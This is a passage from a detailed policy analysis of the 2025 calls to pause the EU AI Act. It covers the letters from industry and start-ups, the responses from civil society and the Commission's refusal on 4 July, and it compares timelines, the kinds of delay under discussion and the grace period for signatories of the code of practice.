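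An informal promise to the providers would not have added much either. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews that European data protection authorities had given companies time to adjust after two court rulings upset the rules on sending personal data abroad. But the Commission could not fine providers of new general-purpose models before August 2026 anyway. Standerski and others spoke of pausing "enforcement", but legislators had to move the application date to change anything in 2025.

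Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission's internal discussions about a delay had so far covered only the high-risk rules. He named no official as his source, but DLA Piper had expected the same focus, and the report fits with Virkkunen's confidence that the code was only weeks away. Ministers and the Commission therefore meant different things by "stop the clock". The dispute over the code had helped to start the talk of a pause, but the pause the Commission was discussing would not have delayed the duties that the code explained.

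The governments also had some control over whether Standerski's condition was met. Once the code came out, the member states had to assess it with the Commission, and Bertuzzi noted that the code might miss 2 August if any of them asked for changes. A government that wanted more time could therefore, in principle, have helped cause the delay that justified a pause.

Standerski spent the rest of the interview on how the Act would work in practice. His greatest worry was that 27 countries would apply it in 27 different ways. He wanted the AI regulators of several member states to run joint sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can test systems. He also wanted more money for the AI Office in the next EU budget. He did not want to return to a time before the Act. Further talks were planned at a summit in Gdańsk on 17 and 18 June, in the Council on 24 June and at the AI Board on 30 June.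 He hoped Denmark would continue the debate when it took over the presidency in July.

### Sweden raises it with EU leaders

The idea of a pause reached heads of government in the last week of June. On 23 June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told his parliament's EU committee what he planned to raise at the European Council later that week. According to the parliamentary record, the Riksdag's *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), he gave the AI Act taking effect without common standards as an example of confusing EU rules. He saw a risk that Europe would fall further behind in technology and that companies would not offer new products there.

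In that statement Kristersson described a problem and did not ask for a pause. His office went further two days later. It confirmed that he would raise pausing the Act's implementation at the summit, which made him the first head of government to call for one, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission remained committed to the Act's main goals, but that "all options remain open" in its work on simplification. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative in the European Parliament, was more specific than the prime minister. She wanted to stop the clock for "certain parts" of the Act if the standards were not ready in time, Biometric Update reports in *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*

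On 30 June Jessica Rosencrantz, Sweden's minister for EU affairs, told the committee that Kristersson had raised the AI rules and the need for common standards at the summit, according to the Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025). She did not mention a pause or describe any response from the other leaders. AI was a small item at the summit; by her account, Ukraine, the Middle East, defence and the EU's role in the world dominated the meeting.

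Kristersson's argument applies better to high-risk systems than to general-purpose models, where the code was meant to stand in for the missing standards. He did not separate the two groups of rules, and neither did the European founders and executives who cited him in a letter around 1 July asking for a pause in the whole Act. *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (MLex, 2025) summarises the letter.

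Sweden's Kristersson wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in July, the same month the Commission publicly ruled out a pause. He asked her to include a grace period for the AI Act in the coming amendments, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

### Could a pause have come in time?

The general-purpose duties started on 2 August, 57 days after the ministers met on 6 June. The eight weeks normally reserved for national parliaments would have taken up 56 of those days, so only an urgent procedure could have delivered a pause in time. The next table shows when a pause would have entered into force if legislators had worked as fast as they did on the two 2025 precedents.

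| Date of the Commission's proposal | In force at the sustainability pace (50 days) | In force at the battery pace (71 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, the first press report | 15 July | 5 August |
| 6 June, the ministers' meeting | 26 July | 16 August |
| 1 October, the first day of the fourth quarter | 20 November | 11 December |

At the faster pace, the Commission could have waited until 13 June and still had a law in force on 2 August. At the slower pace, it would have had to act by 23 May, three days before the first press report. The parliamentary calendar made June even tighter, because Parliament's last plenary session before the summer ended on 10 July, the day it voted on the batteries proposal. A proposal made on 6 June would have had 34 days to reach a vote by then, two fewer than the sustainability pause had needed.

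The drafting would have been fairly easy. An amending regulation could have given the chapter on general-purpose models a later start date. Replacing the date in Article 113(b) would also have delayed the chapter on penalties, so legislators would have needed to give the two chapters separate dates. They would also have had to decide what to do with the August 2027 deadline for models already on the market, since a two-year pause would have given new models the same deadline and left no reason to distinguish between them.

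The amendment would then have needed a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In June it was far from clear that governments would agree on a text. The sustainability pause went through quickly because the Commission had a draft, the EU's leaders had asked for it, and neither Parliament nor the Council amended it. There was no draft for AI. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply, Poland wanted a delay tied to the missing tools, and Spain objected to a pause. Each of these positions would have required a different law, and a single amendment in Parliament or the Council could have used up the remaining days.

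The battery pause shows that the Commission could have acted earlier. It proposed that law on 21 May, nearly three weeks after the code's deadline, and the law entered into force on 31 July. If the same package had included a proposal on general-purpose models, and it had moved at the same speed, it would have taken effect two days before the duties began. The Commission chose to wait for the autumn, which in practice left the August date in place regardless of what ministers said in June.

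A pause proposed in the fourth quarter could have suspended the duties after they had started. The sustainability directive did something similar for companies whose first reporting year had begun in January, more than three months before the directive passed. But by 20 November, the earliest date in the table, providers of new models would have been under the duties for 110 days, and those that had complied would already have paid for much of the work.

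A pause would also have been harder to justify by the time Parliament could vote, because the code came out on 10 July, the last day of that plenary session. Under Standerski's test, the case for delaying the general-purpose duties would then have depended on whether the Commission and the member states approved the code before 2 August.

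## The letters asking for a pause, and the replies

Between 26 June and 3 July 2025, three groups publicly asked for a pause in the AI Act: CCIA Europe, the trade association for large technology companies; start-up founders and investors; and the heads of several dozen European businesses. News reports sometimes treated the three appeals as one, but the groups wanted pauses of different lengths and stood to gain different things.

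### Three appeals in eight days

CCIA Europe published its statement on 26 June, while EU leaders were meeting in Brussels. Its members are mostly large American companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Apple, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. The association wrote in its own name, without members' signatures. It asked the leaders to instruct the Commission to change its "unrealistic timeline" and to postpone the Act's implementation "until all missing elements are in place".

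CCIA Europe asked for a pause in the whole Act and named no end date, though its most specific complaint concerned the general-purpose rules, which were 37 days away and still had no code. It also wanted companies to have "a fair compliance window", so the pause would presumably have continued after the code came out. The US Chamber of Commerce had backed a delay earlier that month. Helzer, writing for the Chamber, listed the late code among several gaps but also objected to the Act's wording, which more time alone would not have changed.

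Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health technology company Kry, drafted the second appeal after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. He gathered close to 30 signatures within days, according to *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), the article that the start-up news site Sifted published with the letter on 30 June. Caroli and Uuk (2025), a former parliamentary adviser and a policy researcher, counted 33 in their reply to the letters, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. The signatories included Anton Osika of Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language requests, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, Fredrik Hjelm of the scooter company Voi, and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings.

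The founders and investors wrote to the member states, according to FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause*. They wanted a pause until the law was clear, according to MLex's summary, and did not say how long that might take. They denied wanting "delay for delay's sake" and called the planned rollout a "rushed ticking time bomb".

The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the third appeal, which became public on 3 July. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and has more than 110 supporting organisations. The signatories wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three of her commissioners, including Henna Virkkunen. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" and specified that it should cover both the general-purpose duties due in August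 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026.

| | General-purpose duties begin | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| The Act as it stood | August 2025 | From August 2026 |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | When the missing guidance exists, plus time to comply | When the standards exist, plus time to comply |
| Founders and investors, 30 June | When the law is clear | When the law is clear |
| Company heads, 3 July | August 2027 | From August 2028 |

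The company heads were the only group to ask for a pause of fixed length. This would have made planning easier, but the general-purpose duties would not have started until 2027 even if the code had been published the next day. The company heads wrote 30 days before those duties began, which was too late to pass a new law even as quickly as the sustainability pause. A European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the day after they wrote.

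### Who signed on 3 July, and who did not

Reports gave different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported 44 chief executives. Reuters' *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) reported 45 companies, heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported 46 heads of companies and associations, and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* reported 49 business leaders. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 employers.

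The organisers' page later listed 58 names. The eight missing from RCR Wireless's earlier list of 50 include the aerospace and defence association ASD, the Dutch Startup Association and the photo-editing company Photoroom, so organisations probably kept signing after the letter came out. Some of the disagreement over the total may also come from how people counted, since four of the 50 earlier entries are associations or the initiative itself, leaving 46 companies.

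Alphabet and Meta did not sign the company heads' letter, though some reports said they did. The error may have started with a compressed sentence in the Reuters explainer, which reported that "groups representing" Alphabet and Meta, and European companies such as Mistral and ASML, had urged the Commission to delay the Act. That was true of CCIA Europe and the company heads taken together. Ashcroft's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* then described the signatories as more than 45 European companies "including Google owner Alphabet and Meta". Eleven days after its explainer, Reuters made the same mistake in *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025).

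Reports named other companies by mistake. *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* (Jackson, 2025) listed SAP, Spotify and Deutsche Bank as backers of the letter, but none of them is on the organisers' list. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet) named Siemens, but the list has Siemens Energy, a separate company. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, had refused to sign. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, he thought the proposal didn't go far enough, because he wanted legislators to revise the law as well as delay it.

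These errors made the letter look like an American lobbying effort. According to heise, large American technology companies had until then done most of the lobbying against the Act. But in 2023, before the Act passed, more than 150 European managers had already asked legislators to reconsider the plans.

Of the 58 names, 52 are companies and six are associations or the initiative itself. Most of the companies use AI or build it into other products and services, among them Lufthansa, Carrefour, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the toymaker Ravensburger. Mistral, which makes language models, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, clearly provide general-purpose models. A few others might, such as the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, depending on how much computing power they used for training. For nearly all the rest, the duties that began in August 2025 applied to their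 AI suppliers.

Many of them were nevertheless worried about those duties. According to SiliconANGLE, many European executives feared that using a large language model would bring them under the same rules as its developer, and they were especially worried about liability for copyright infringement. The Commission's guidelines largely resolved the first concern on 18 July, since most companies that adapt a model fall below the computing threshold for becoming a provider. The company heads didn't have those guidelines on 3 July, which illustrates their complaint about missing guidance.

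### Complying with rules that nobody has explained

The founders made this argument most directly. They wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form", a line that Caroli and Uuk quote. CCIA Europe and the company heads also pointed to the missing code.

Caroli and Uuk replied on 10 July that the rules did exist. Articles 53 and 55 would bind providers from August, and the code was only a voluntary aid to meeting them. Companies had also known the date for a year. Caroli and Uuk date the Act's publication to June 2024 and Jackson to 12 July, but either date left more than a year before the duties began. Caroli had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, had taken part in drafting the code.

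Caroli and Uuk are right about the law, but a year's notice of a date doesn't tell a provider what it has to do by then. When they wrote, the Commission still hadn't published its template for the training summary. They described the code as ready because participants in the drafting had seen an overview of the final text on 3 July, but the Commission didn't publish the text itself until a few hours after their article. Until then, a provider relying on public documents was still working from the March draft.

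Caroli and Uuk's case is stronger on the safety duties in Article 55. Only a few companies have models with systemic risk, and many of them already followed commitments that leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Several had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Caroli and Uuk add that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, had acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. They concede that the published frameworks were weaker on transparency and copyright, but thought any provider could manage those duties and that some companies lacked the will.

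No pause would have removed all the uncertainty about the AI Act. Anna-Lena Kempf, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*, says that every new law is unclear at first because no court or authority has yet decided how to apply it. Those decisions usually come only once somebody has to obey the law, so a two-year pause would mostly have delayed them by two years.

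The missing explanation does support a short delay to the general-purpose duties. Moving the application date by 69 days, to 10 October 2025, would have given providers back the time they lost because the code was late. The company heads asked for a delay more than ten times as long. Providers could also catch up during the first year, when there were no fines.

The same argument was premature for high-risk systems in July 2025, because the main duties were 13 months away and the Commission could still publish its guidance in time.

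### More time for a stricter code

Some rightsholders also wanted more time because they thought the code was becoming too weak. In Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025), Oscar Höglund, a co-founder of the music company Epidemic Sound, said the code needed more work because it was "at risk of watering down the copyright-related obligations". He thought a pause would give the EU a chance to protect artists better.

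Major copyright holders had already attacked the third draft in March. In a statement that Fortune (2025) quotes, they said it set the bar so low that it offered "no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers when AI companies' web crawlers came across their work. Their complaint was about the content of the code, which the drafters could have worked on for longer without any change to the law.

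A pause in the Act would have been bad for rightsholders. If legislators had moved the application date to August 2027, providers of new models would not have needed a copyright policy or a training summary until then. Rightsholders would have waited two more years for the summaries, which could help them find out whose works a company had used. Höglund's concern supports a longer drafting period, with the duties in Article 53 still starting on time.

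### The late standards

CCIA Europe wanted a pause for "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed". Stephanie Leonard, who runs government affairs at the navigation company TomTom, said "the Commission is simply not ready to implement the rules it has drafted". She pointed to the lack of agreed standards and unclear rules for businesses that use other companies' AI. TomTom's co-founder Harold Goddijn signed both the start-up letter and the letter of 3 July.

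The argument that the standards were late mainly concerns high-risk systems. Their providers have to meet detailed requirements on matters such as testing and human oversight, and the harmonised standards were meant to turn those requirements into specific things an engineer can check. For general-purpose models, the code took the place of standards, so late standards were not a separate reason to postpone the duties due to apply in August 2025.

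Civil-society groups answered the argument on 9 July in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, drafted the letter with the consumer organisation BEUC, CDT Europe and the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and Corporate Europe Observatory, and nine individual experts, most of them academics. They called the demands to stop the clock "especially regrettable" because industry actors were themselves "mainly responsible for delaying this process".

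If that is true, a pause would reward companies for their own slowness, a weakness Standerski had acknowledged in June. But the letter contains little evidence for it. The signatories cite a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation to support the related claim that industry heavily influences the standards, but companies could do that without delaying them. The signatories also treat "industry" as one body, though nobody has shown that Ravensburger or Carrefour held up a technical committee.

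The argument about blame is weakest for small companies, which have few people to send to such committees and would suffer most from having no standard to follow. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, a later appeal on behalf of smaller technology companies, asked the Commission to delay enforcing the high-risk duties because most of the standards would not be finished in time. It covered only the part of the Act that depends on the standards, which made it easier to defend than the letter of 3 July.

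*The Washington Effect*, an analysis by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, takes a position between these two. A delay to the high-risk rules could give the standards bodies time to finish their work, the AI Office time to hire inspectors and member states time to set up their authorities. But the delay would be credible only if the law required visible progress on all three. That condition would address part of EDRi's objection, because companies could not simply wait for the next extension.

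### Overlapping rules and 27 regulators

In their letter, the company heads complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" but gave no example of an overlap. ZVEI (2025), the German electrical and digital industry association, gave two in a June position paper. One is that the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define a safety component differently, so the same product in the same risk assessment could count as a safety component under one law but not the other. The classification helps determine whether the AI inside a machine is high-risk under the AI Act, so a manufacturer needs a clear answer before it can plan anything else.

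ZVEI's other example is the directive on radio equipment, which covers most wireless devices. In July 2024 the Commission made a first proposal on how the directive and the AI Act should fit together, but almost a year later it had still not finished the proposal.

Both examples concern AI in physical products and therefore the high-risk rules. A pause would not remove either conflict, because that would require legislators to change a definition or the Commission to finish its proposal. But a pause would save a manufacturer from redesigning its procedures around a definition that might soon change. General-purpose models have fewer such overlaps. The closest is copyright, where Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with existing EU law.

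Hugo Weber of the e-commerce software company Mirakl, whose co-founder signed the letter, described a related problem in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The Act gives different duties to the provider of an AI system and to its deployer, the organisation that uses it. A deployer can become a provider by making a "substantial modification", which Weber said nobody could define. The question matters a great deal to a company that customises software it has bought, but it too concerns AI systems, which the code of practice does not cover. Weber also said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act".

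Weber also feared that regulators in the 27 member states would interpret the Act differently. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia likewise warned Sifted that without a "harmonised baseline" countries would enforce divergent rules and split the single market. According to SiliconANGLE, the founders had this concern about general-purpose models in particular.

The fear of inconsistent national enforcement was largely misplaced for general-purpose models, because their providers answer to the Commission. It is reasonable for high-risk systems, because national authorities enforce most of the rules on them. But a pause would help only if governments used the time to agree on a common approach.

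### Would European companies lose ground?

The founders argued that rivals in the United States, Britain and Asia had clearer rules, and that start-ups might leave Europe. Julia Elf, who founded the health company Elfcare with Schildt, told Sifted that the Act would make the market more concentrated because only big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff. ECIPE's *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act*, an essay from a free-trade think tank, argues that Europe is behind in adopting AI and that economies rarely catch up under muddled and restrictive regulation.

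CCIA Europe said that €3.4 trillion was at stake, the amount the Commission expected AI as a whole to add to the EU economy by 2030. CCIA Europe did not estimate how much of that the Act would cost, or how much a pause would save.

Elf's point about fixed costs is sound, but it applies only partly to the general-purpose duties. These duties bind every provider that sells in the EU, including OpenAI and Google, so European providers face no stricter rules there than their American competitors do. The extra duties under Article 55 fall mostly on American companies, and the open-source exemption spares some small providers half the duties in Article 53. The cost would matter most for a young European developer competing with an American one that does not yet sell in Europe and so has no EU duties.

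Companies that build on other people's models even stood to lose from a pause. Until 2027, a bank or an airline that wanted to add a language model to its service would have had no right under the Act to the provider's information on what the model can and cannot do.

Weber worried about losing access to American models altogether. Weber told Sifted that OpenAI had threatened to leave the EU if the rules became too strict, and that European companies would be less efficient without the latest models. If the threat was serious, it was a reason to delay the general-purpose duties. Jackson reports that Apple, Google and Meta had recently delayed or cancelled AI products in the EU. But these decisions came before the duties applied, and Jackson connects them with an earlier dispute about which data companies could use for training. They show that companies hold products back from Europe, but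 not that Articles 53 and 55 would cause this.

Sébastien Pant of BEUC had answered this kind of warning in April, when he told Euronews that if a company could not guarantee that its product respected the law, the product was not yet safe to release and consumers were not missing out. His argument is convincing for dangerous products, but less so for a safe product whose maker can't tell what the law requires.

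Caroli and Uuk doubted that the company heads believed their own argument. They pointed out that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who signed the letter, had said publicly three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. (Mistral later signed the code as well.) Mensch may have changed his mind or thought the missing code was a new problem. Either way, his earlier remark is weak evidence about the costs for the other 51 companies.

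The case is stronger for pausing the high-risk duties, which fall directly on manufacturers such as Philips and Siemens Energy if they put AI into regulated products or critical infrastructure. But Caroli and Uuk objected that a pause would penalise competitors that had already paid to comply, and would deter investment by making the law less predictable. Neither side offered figures to compare the savings with these losses.

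### A pause to simplify the law

The company heads wanted the two years to allow for "further simplification of the new rules" as well as catching up with missing documents. They said they had developed detailed proposals but did not set them out in the letter. The EU had also combined a delay with simplification for its sustainability laws.

One practical reason to combine the two steps is that a company complying on time with a rule legislators are about to change may spend money on something that soon becomes unnecessary. This applied to the high-risk rules, on which the Commission was consulting until 18 July 2025. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission was considering changes both to the classification of high-risk systems and to the duties of companies that provide, import, distribute or use them. No comparable plan existed for Articles 53 and 55. The company heads wanted the review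 to cover general-purpose models too, but their wish to reopen those articles was a weak reason to suspend them.

The signatories of the civil-society letter feared that simplification would weaken the law. They pointed to the first simplification package, which they said had greatly reduced the reach of the sustainability laws and had led the European Ombudsman to investigate how the Commission prepared it. They therefore feared that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could grow. They asked for evidence that any change was necessary, a full impact assessment and a public consultation. They also wanted the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say.

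Supporters of a pause disagreed about how much they wanted to change. Nils Rauer, another lawyer at Pinsent Masons, stressed that the company heads did not question the need for AI rules and were asking for legal certainty. Karl Rosander of Nordic Air Defence, a drone company that Quinn lists among those behind the start-up letter, told Sifted that the Act "needs to be rethought". He noted that the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the boom in generative AI. A few clarified definitions could have been enough for Mirakl, with its 10% of objections, but Rosander wanted a different law.

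Opponents also worried about the signal a pause would send. *Don't abandon our values*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concedes that the AI Office was still being built up, that the standards needed much work and that the code was stuck in legal and political disputes, but argues that a long delay would suggest the EU had lost confidence in its own law. Caroli and Uuk added that large majorities in surveys in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to proceed as planned. Those surveys are relevant to whether the Act should survive, but respondents can hardly judge whether a copyright policy is feasible by August.

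Holger Mueller of the research firm Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that after a long pause the Act would probably need replacing altogether, because its rules would hardly fit the technology of 2027 and 2028. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, a legal commentary published in The Regulatory Review in November 2025, proposes regular revision instead. Legislators would collect data on the Act's effects and revise it when thresholds set in advance were passed, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies. They could do this while the duties were in force, and would learn more that way, because a suspended rule produces no incident reports or compliance costs to measure.

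## The Commission's refusal and what it left open

### Virkkunen's interview

Politico ran an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in the week of 30 June, as the founders and company heads published their letters. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the rules on high-risk systems, based partly on whether the technical standards for those rules were finished. Earlier in June, Virkkunen had only asked ministers to keep the option of a delay open. Roccia (2025), in *A view from Brussels*, thought the August date turned "rumors into real prospects".

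According to a journalist who questioned the Commission about the interview on 4 July, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would then decide on a pause in light of them, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final.

Together these statements imply a delay of about a year. If the standards bodies met their original target of August 2025, companies would have their year before the high-risk duties began in August 2026, and nobody would need a delay. But the journalist said the standards were not expected until summer 2026, and a year from then would move the duties to summer 2027. Luca Bertuzzi of MLex, interviewed in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), also thought a pause of around a year was most likely.

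heise reported a different condition, that Virkkunen would consider a postponement only if the code was not ready in time. This is probably a mistake. Pinsent Masons and the journalist both connected the decision with the standards. On 29 August, seven weeks after the code came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'*, reported that the Commission was still considering a postponement and still assessing progress on the standards.

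Providers of general-purpose models could therefore expect little from the interview, because their duties began on 2 August and the Commission might not decide anything until four weeks later.

### The meetings of 2 and 3 July

Those providers had also been asking for extra time. On 27 June, Google's representatives met a member of Virkkunen's private office and asked about grace periods for complying with the code and the guidelines, because both would appear "only days ahead of their applicability" (Kroet, 2025, *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period*).

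The AI Office held a workshop for providers on 2 July. It invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see the final version of the code, according to *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The agenda also included the "benefits of signing the Code", according to an internal document cited in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies* (Kroet, 2025).

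Kroet reported that day, citing sources, that the Commission was considering giving companies that signed the code extra time to comply with the Act. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that officials had first suggested this in private meetings with providers, and that the Commission acknowledged it only after journalists found out.

Everyone else involved in the drafting was briefed on 3 July, at the closing plenary. Nearly a thousand people attended, according to Electron Libre's *AI Act: Review of the final plenary session*, and the AI Office presented the code and the guidelines without publishing either. Caroli and Uuk write that participants saw an overview of the final text. A provider that had seen the full text the day before would have been better placed to judge whether it could sign.

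The Commission's most confusing statement came the same day, when a spokesperson said that "the European AI Board is discussing the timing to implement the Code of Practice" and that the end of 2025 was under consideration. According to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025), the Commission planned to present the code within days, expected companies to sign it in August, and thought it would probably take effect at the end of the year. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on digital policy, told Kroet that this would still be "well ahead of the AI Act's enforcement deadlines". On 31 December the duties would have been in force for 151 days, and the Commission could not have fined anyone for another 214.

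Some news outlets understood the statement to mean that the code would not come out until the end of the year. Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025) reported that the guidance might arrive then, six months late. Mukherjee (2025), in *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?*, also described a plan to publish it by the end of the year, which would have been nearly eight months after the 2 May deadline. A company relying on these reports would have expected to spend five months under the new duties without a code, but the Commission published it a week later.

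### The refusal on 4 July

At the Commission's midday briefing on Friday 4 July, a Bloomberg journalist asked for an update on the Act's timetable and when the Commission would give a yes or a no to the businesses and a few member states calling for a pause. Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period", and added that there was no pause either.

The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) also gives the reason for the refusal. The dates are in a law that Parliament and the Council adopted, and the Commission has to enforce it. Regnier said the prohibitions had applied since February, the general-purpose duties would start in August, and the high-risk duties would follow in August 2026. "There's very little we can do about it," he said.

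The Commission could not change the dates by itself, but it could have proposed a law to change them, as it had earlier that year for sustainability reporting and batteries. It had chosen not to do so for AI, although Regnier presented the matter as outside its control.

In the same answer, Regnier said the Commission took the concerns of industry and the member states very seriously, and listed what it could do without changing the legal deadlines. It would present the code in the coming days and was willing to discuss when the code would be implemented, with the end of the year under consideration. It was also open to discussing administrative burdens and would propose a package of simplifications later in the year. He said the Commission had set up a service desk to help companies comply, but in a LinkedIn post about the briefing he described the desk as something it was still working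 on, as IAPP (2025) reported.

Only the talks about the code could make much difference to a model provider that summer. The simplification package would come after the duties had started, and a help desk could only explain them.

The first news reports left out much of this. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) quoted the refusal and the list of dates but none of the offers. IAPP reported that the Commission was still considering a later date for the code.

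### What the journalists asked next

The Bloomberg journalist then asked whether "implementation of the code of practice" referred to the date the code started or the date it was adopted. Regnier first called the drafting process very inclusive. He then said companies would be able to sign once the Commission had presented the code. Because the code was voluntary, he said, "by when the signatories want to commit to that, this can be discussed".

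Regnier clarified that the Commission was not talking about holding back the text, contrary to some reports the day before. But he left unclear whether "commit" referred to the day a company signs or the day it must have the measures in place. His answer would fit a company signing in August and taking until December to set up its copyright procedures, or one waiting until December to sign.

Another journalist said Virkkunen had been wrong to say in her interview that the standards would be ready in August. The journalist asked Regnier to confirm her other two statements, that the Commission would decide on a pause that month and that companies should have a year to comply after the standards were final. Regnier said he would of course confirm what Virkkunen had said, "in the sense that" she was in touch with industry and would make sure the Commission addressed its concerns. He pointed out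 that the Commission does not write the standards, and said "they will be ready when they will be ready". He added that they mainly concerned the high-risk rules and that he had no exact timeline.

The journalist tried once more, asking whether the Commission would take a decision in August. Regnier replied that if Virkkunen said the standards would be ready next month, "we'll take it from there". He did not address the idea of a year to comply. Although the Commission had ruled out a pause a few minutes earlier, he neither confirmed nor withdrew the August decision on whether to have one.

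### Four kinds of delay

Press reports and politicians used the same few phrases, such as "stop the clock" and "grace period", for four different measures. These measures would have affected companies differently, and the Commission did not treat them alike.

| Kind of delay | What it would mean | Position after the 4 July briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the general-purpose duties | Articles 53 and 55 bind providers of new models later than 2 August 2025 | The Commission refused |
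| Postponing the code's implementation | Signatories get more time for the measures in the code | The Commission left it open and suggested the end of 2025 |
| Delaying enforcement | The Commission starts to investigate and fine some time after the duties begin | The Act already provided for this, until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones |
| Postponing the high-risk rules | Companies comply with the high-risk duties later than August 2026 | Regnier called the date a legal deadline, but the August decision was still pending |

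A pause in the general-purpose duties would have freed a company planning to release a new model in September 2025 from the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. If only the code were delayed, the company would still have owed all three. It might even have been worse off, since the code was supposed to be the easiest way to show compliance and the company would have had to find another way until December. The offer was therefore useful only if the AI Office also agreed to enforce the duties leniently for signatories in the meantime.

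Delaying enforcement would have given the same company little new. A Commission spokesperson reminded Mukherjee on 3 July that the power to enforce the general-purpose rules would not begin until August 2026.

The Commission's refusal was least firm on the high-risk rules. Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* that the Commission was not accepting a "generalised" grace period "at this stage". Six days after the briefing, a source told Kroet (2025), in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, that the Commission was considering delaying the high-risk duties if the standards were late, and that this would not affect the rest of the Act. Bertuzzi expected the Commission to present options to the AI Board in September and ministers to approve the result in October.

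The practical argument for such a delay was that the standards needed more time. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Act had allowed two years for them, while a good standard normally takes up to four. But like Standerski, he worried that a later deadline might only slow the work. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who had asked Virkkunen in June what she meant to postpone, found a delay acceptable but told an IAPP event that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needs.

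### Caroli and Uuk's reading of "implementation"

In their article of 10 July, Caroli and Uuk noted that the announcement of the end-2025 date had "sparked confusion", and interpreted it as a promise about how the AI Office would behave. The AI Office would regard companies that signed as acting in good faith and give them time to put the code into practice internally before it took any action. Companies that did not sign would have to show the regulators how else they complied, in a dialogue that could later become an investigation. Fines could follow only after a year, in cases of clear non-compliance.

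This interpretation fits the other evidence better than the idea of a late publication. It matches what Kroet's sources had said on 2 July about a grace period for signatories. On the day the article appeared, another source told Kroet that companies that had signed would not have to comply fully with the new rules on 2 August. It also explains why a date for a voluntary document was worth discussing.

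It is harder to reconcile with Regnier's statement that there was no grace period, unless he meant only the legal duties. Those would still bind signatories from 2 August, whatever the AI Office promised, because it has no power to suspend Article 53. King & Spalding (2025), a law firm, wrote that the general-purpose requirements would start that day "with no grace period or pause". Yet on 22 July Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the Commission had "at last confirmed" a grace period for signatories after initially denying it. The firm was describing the law, while Bertuzzi was describing how the Commission intended to apply it.

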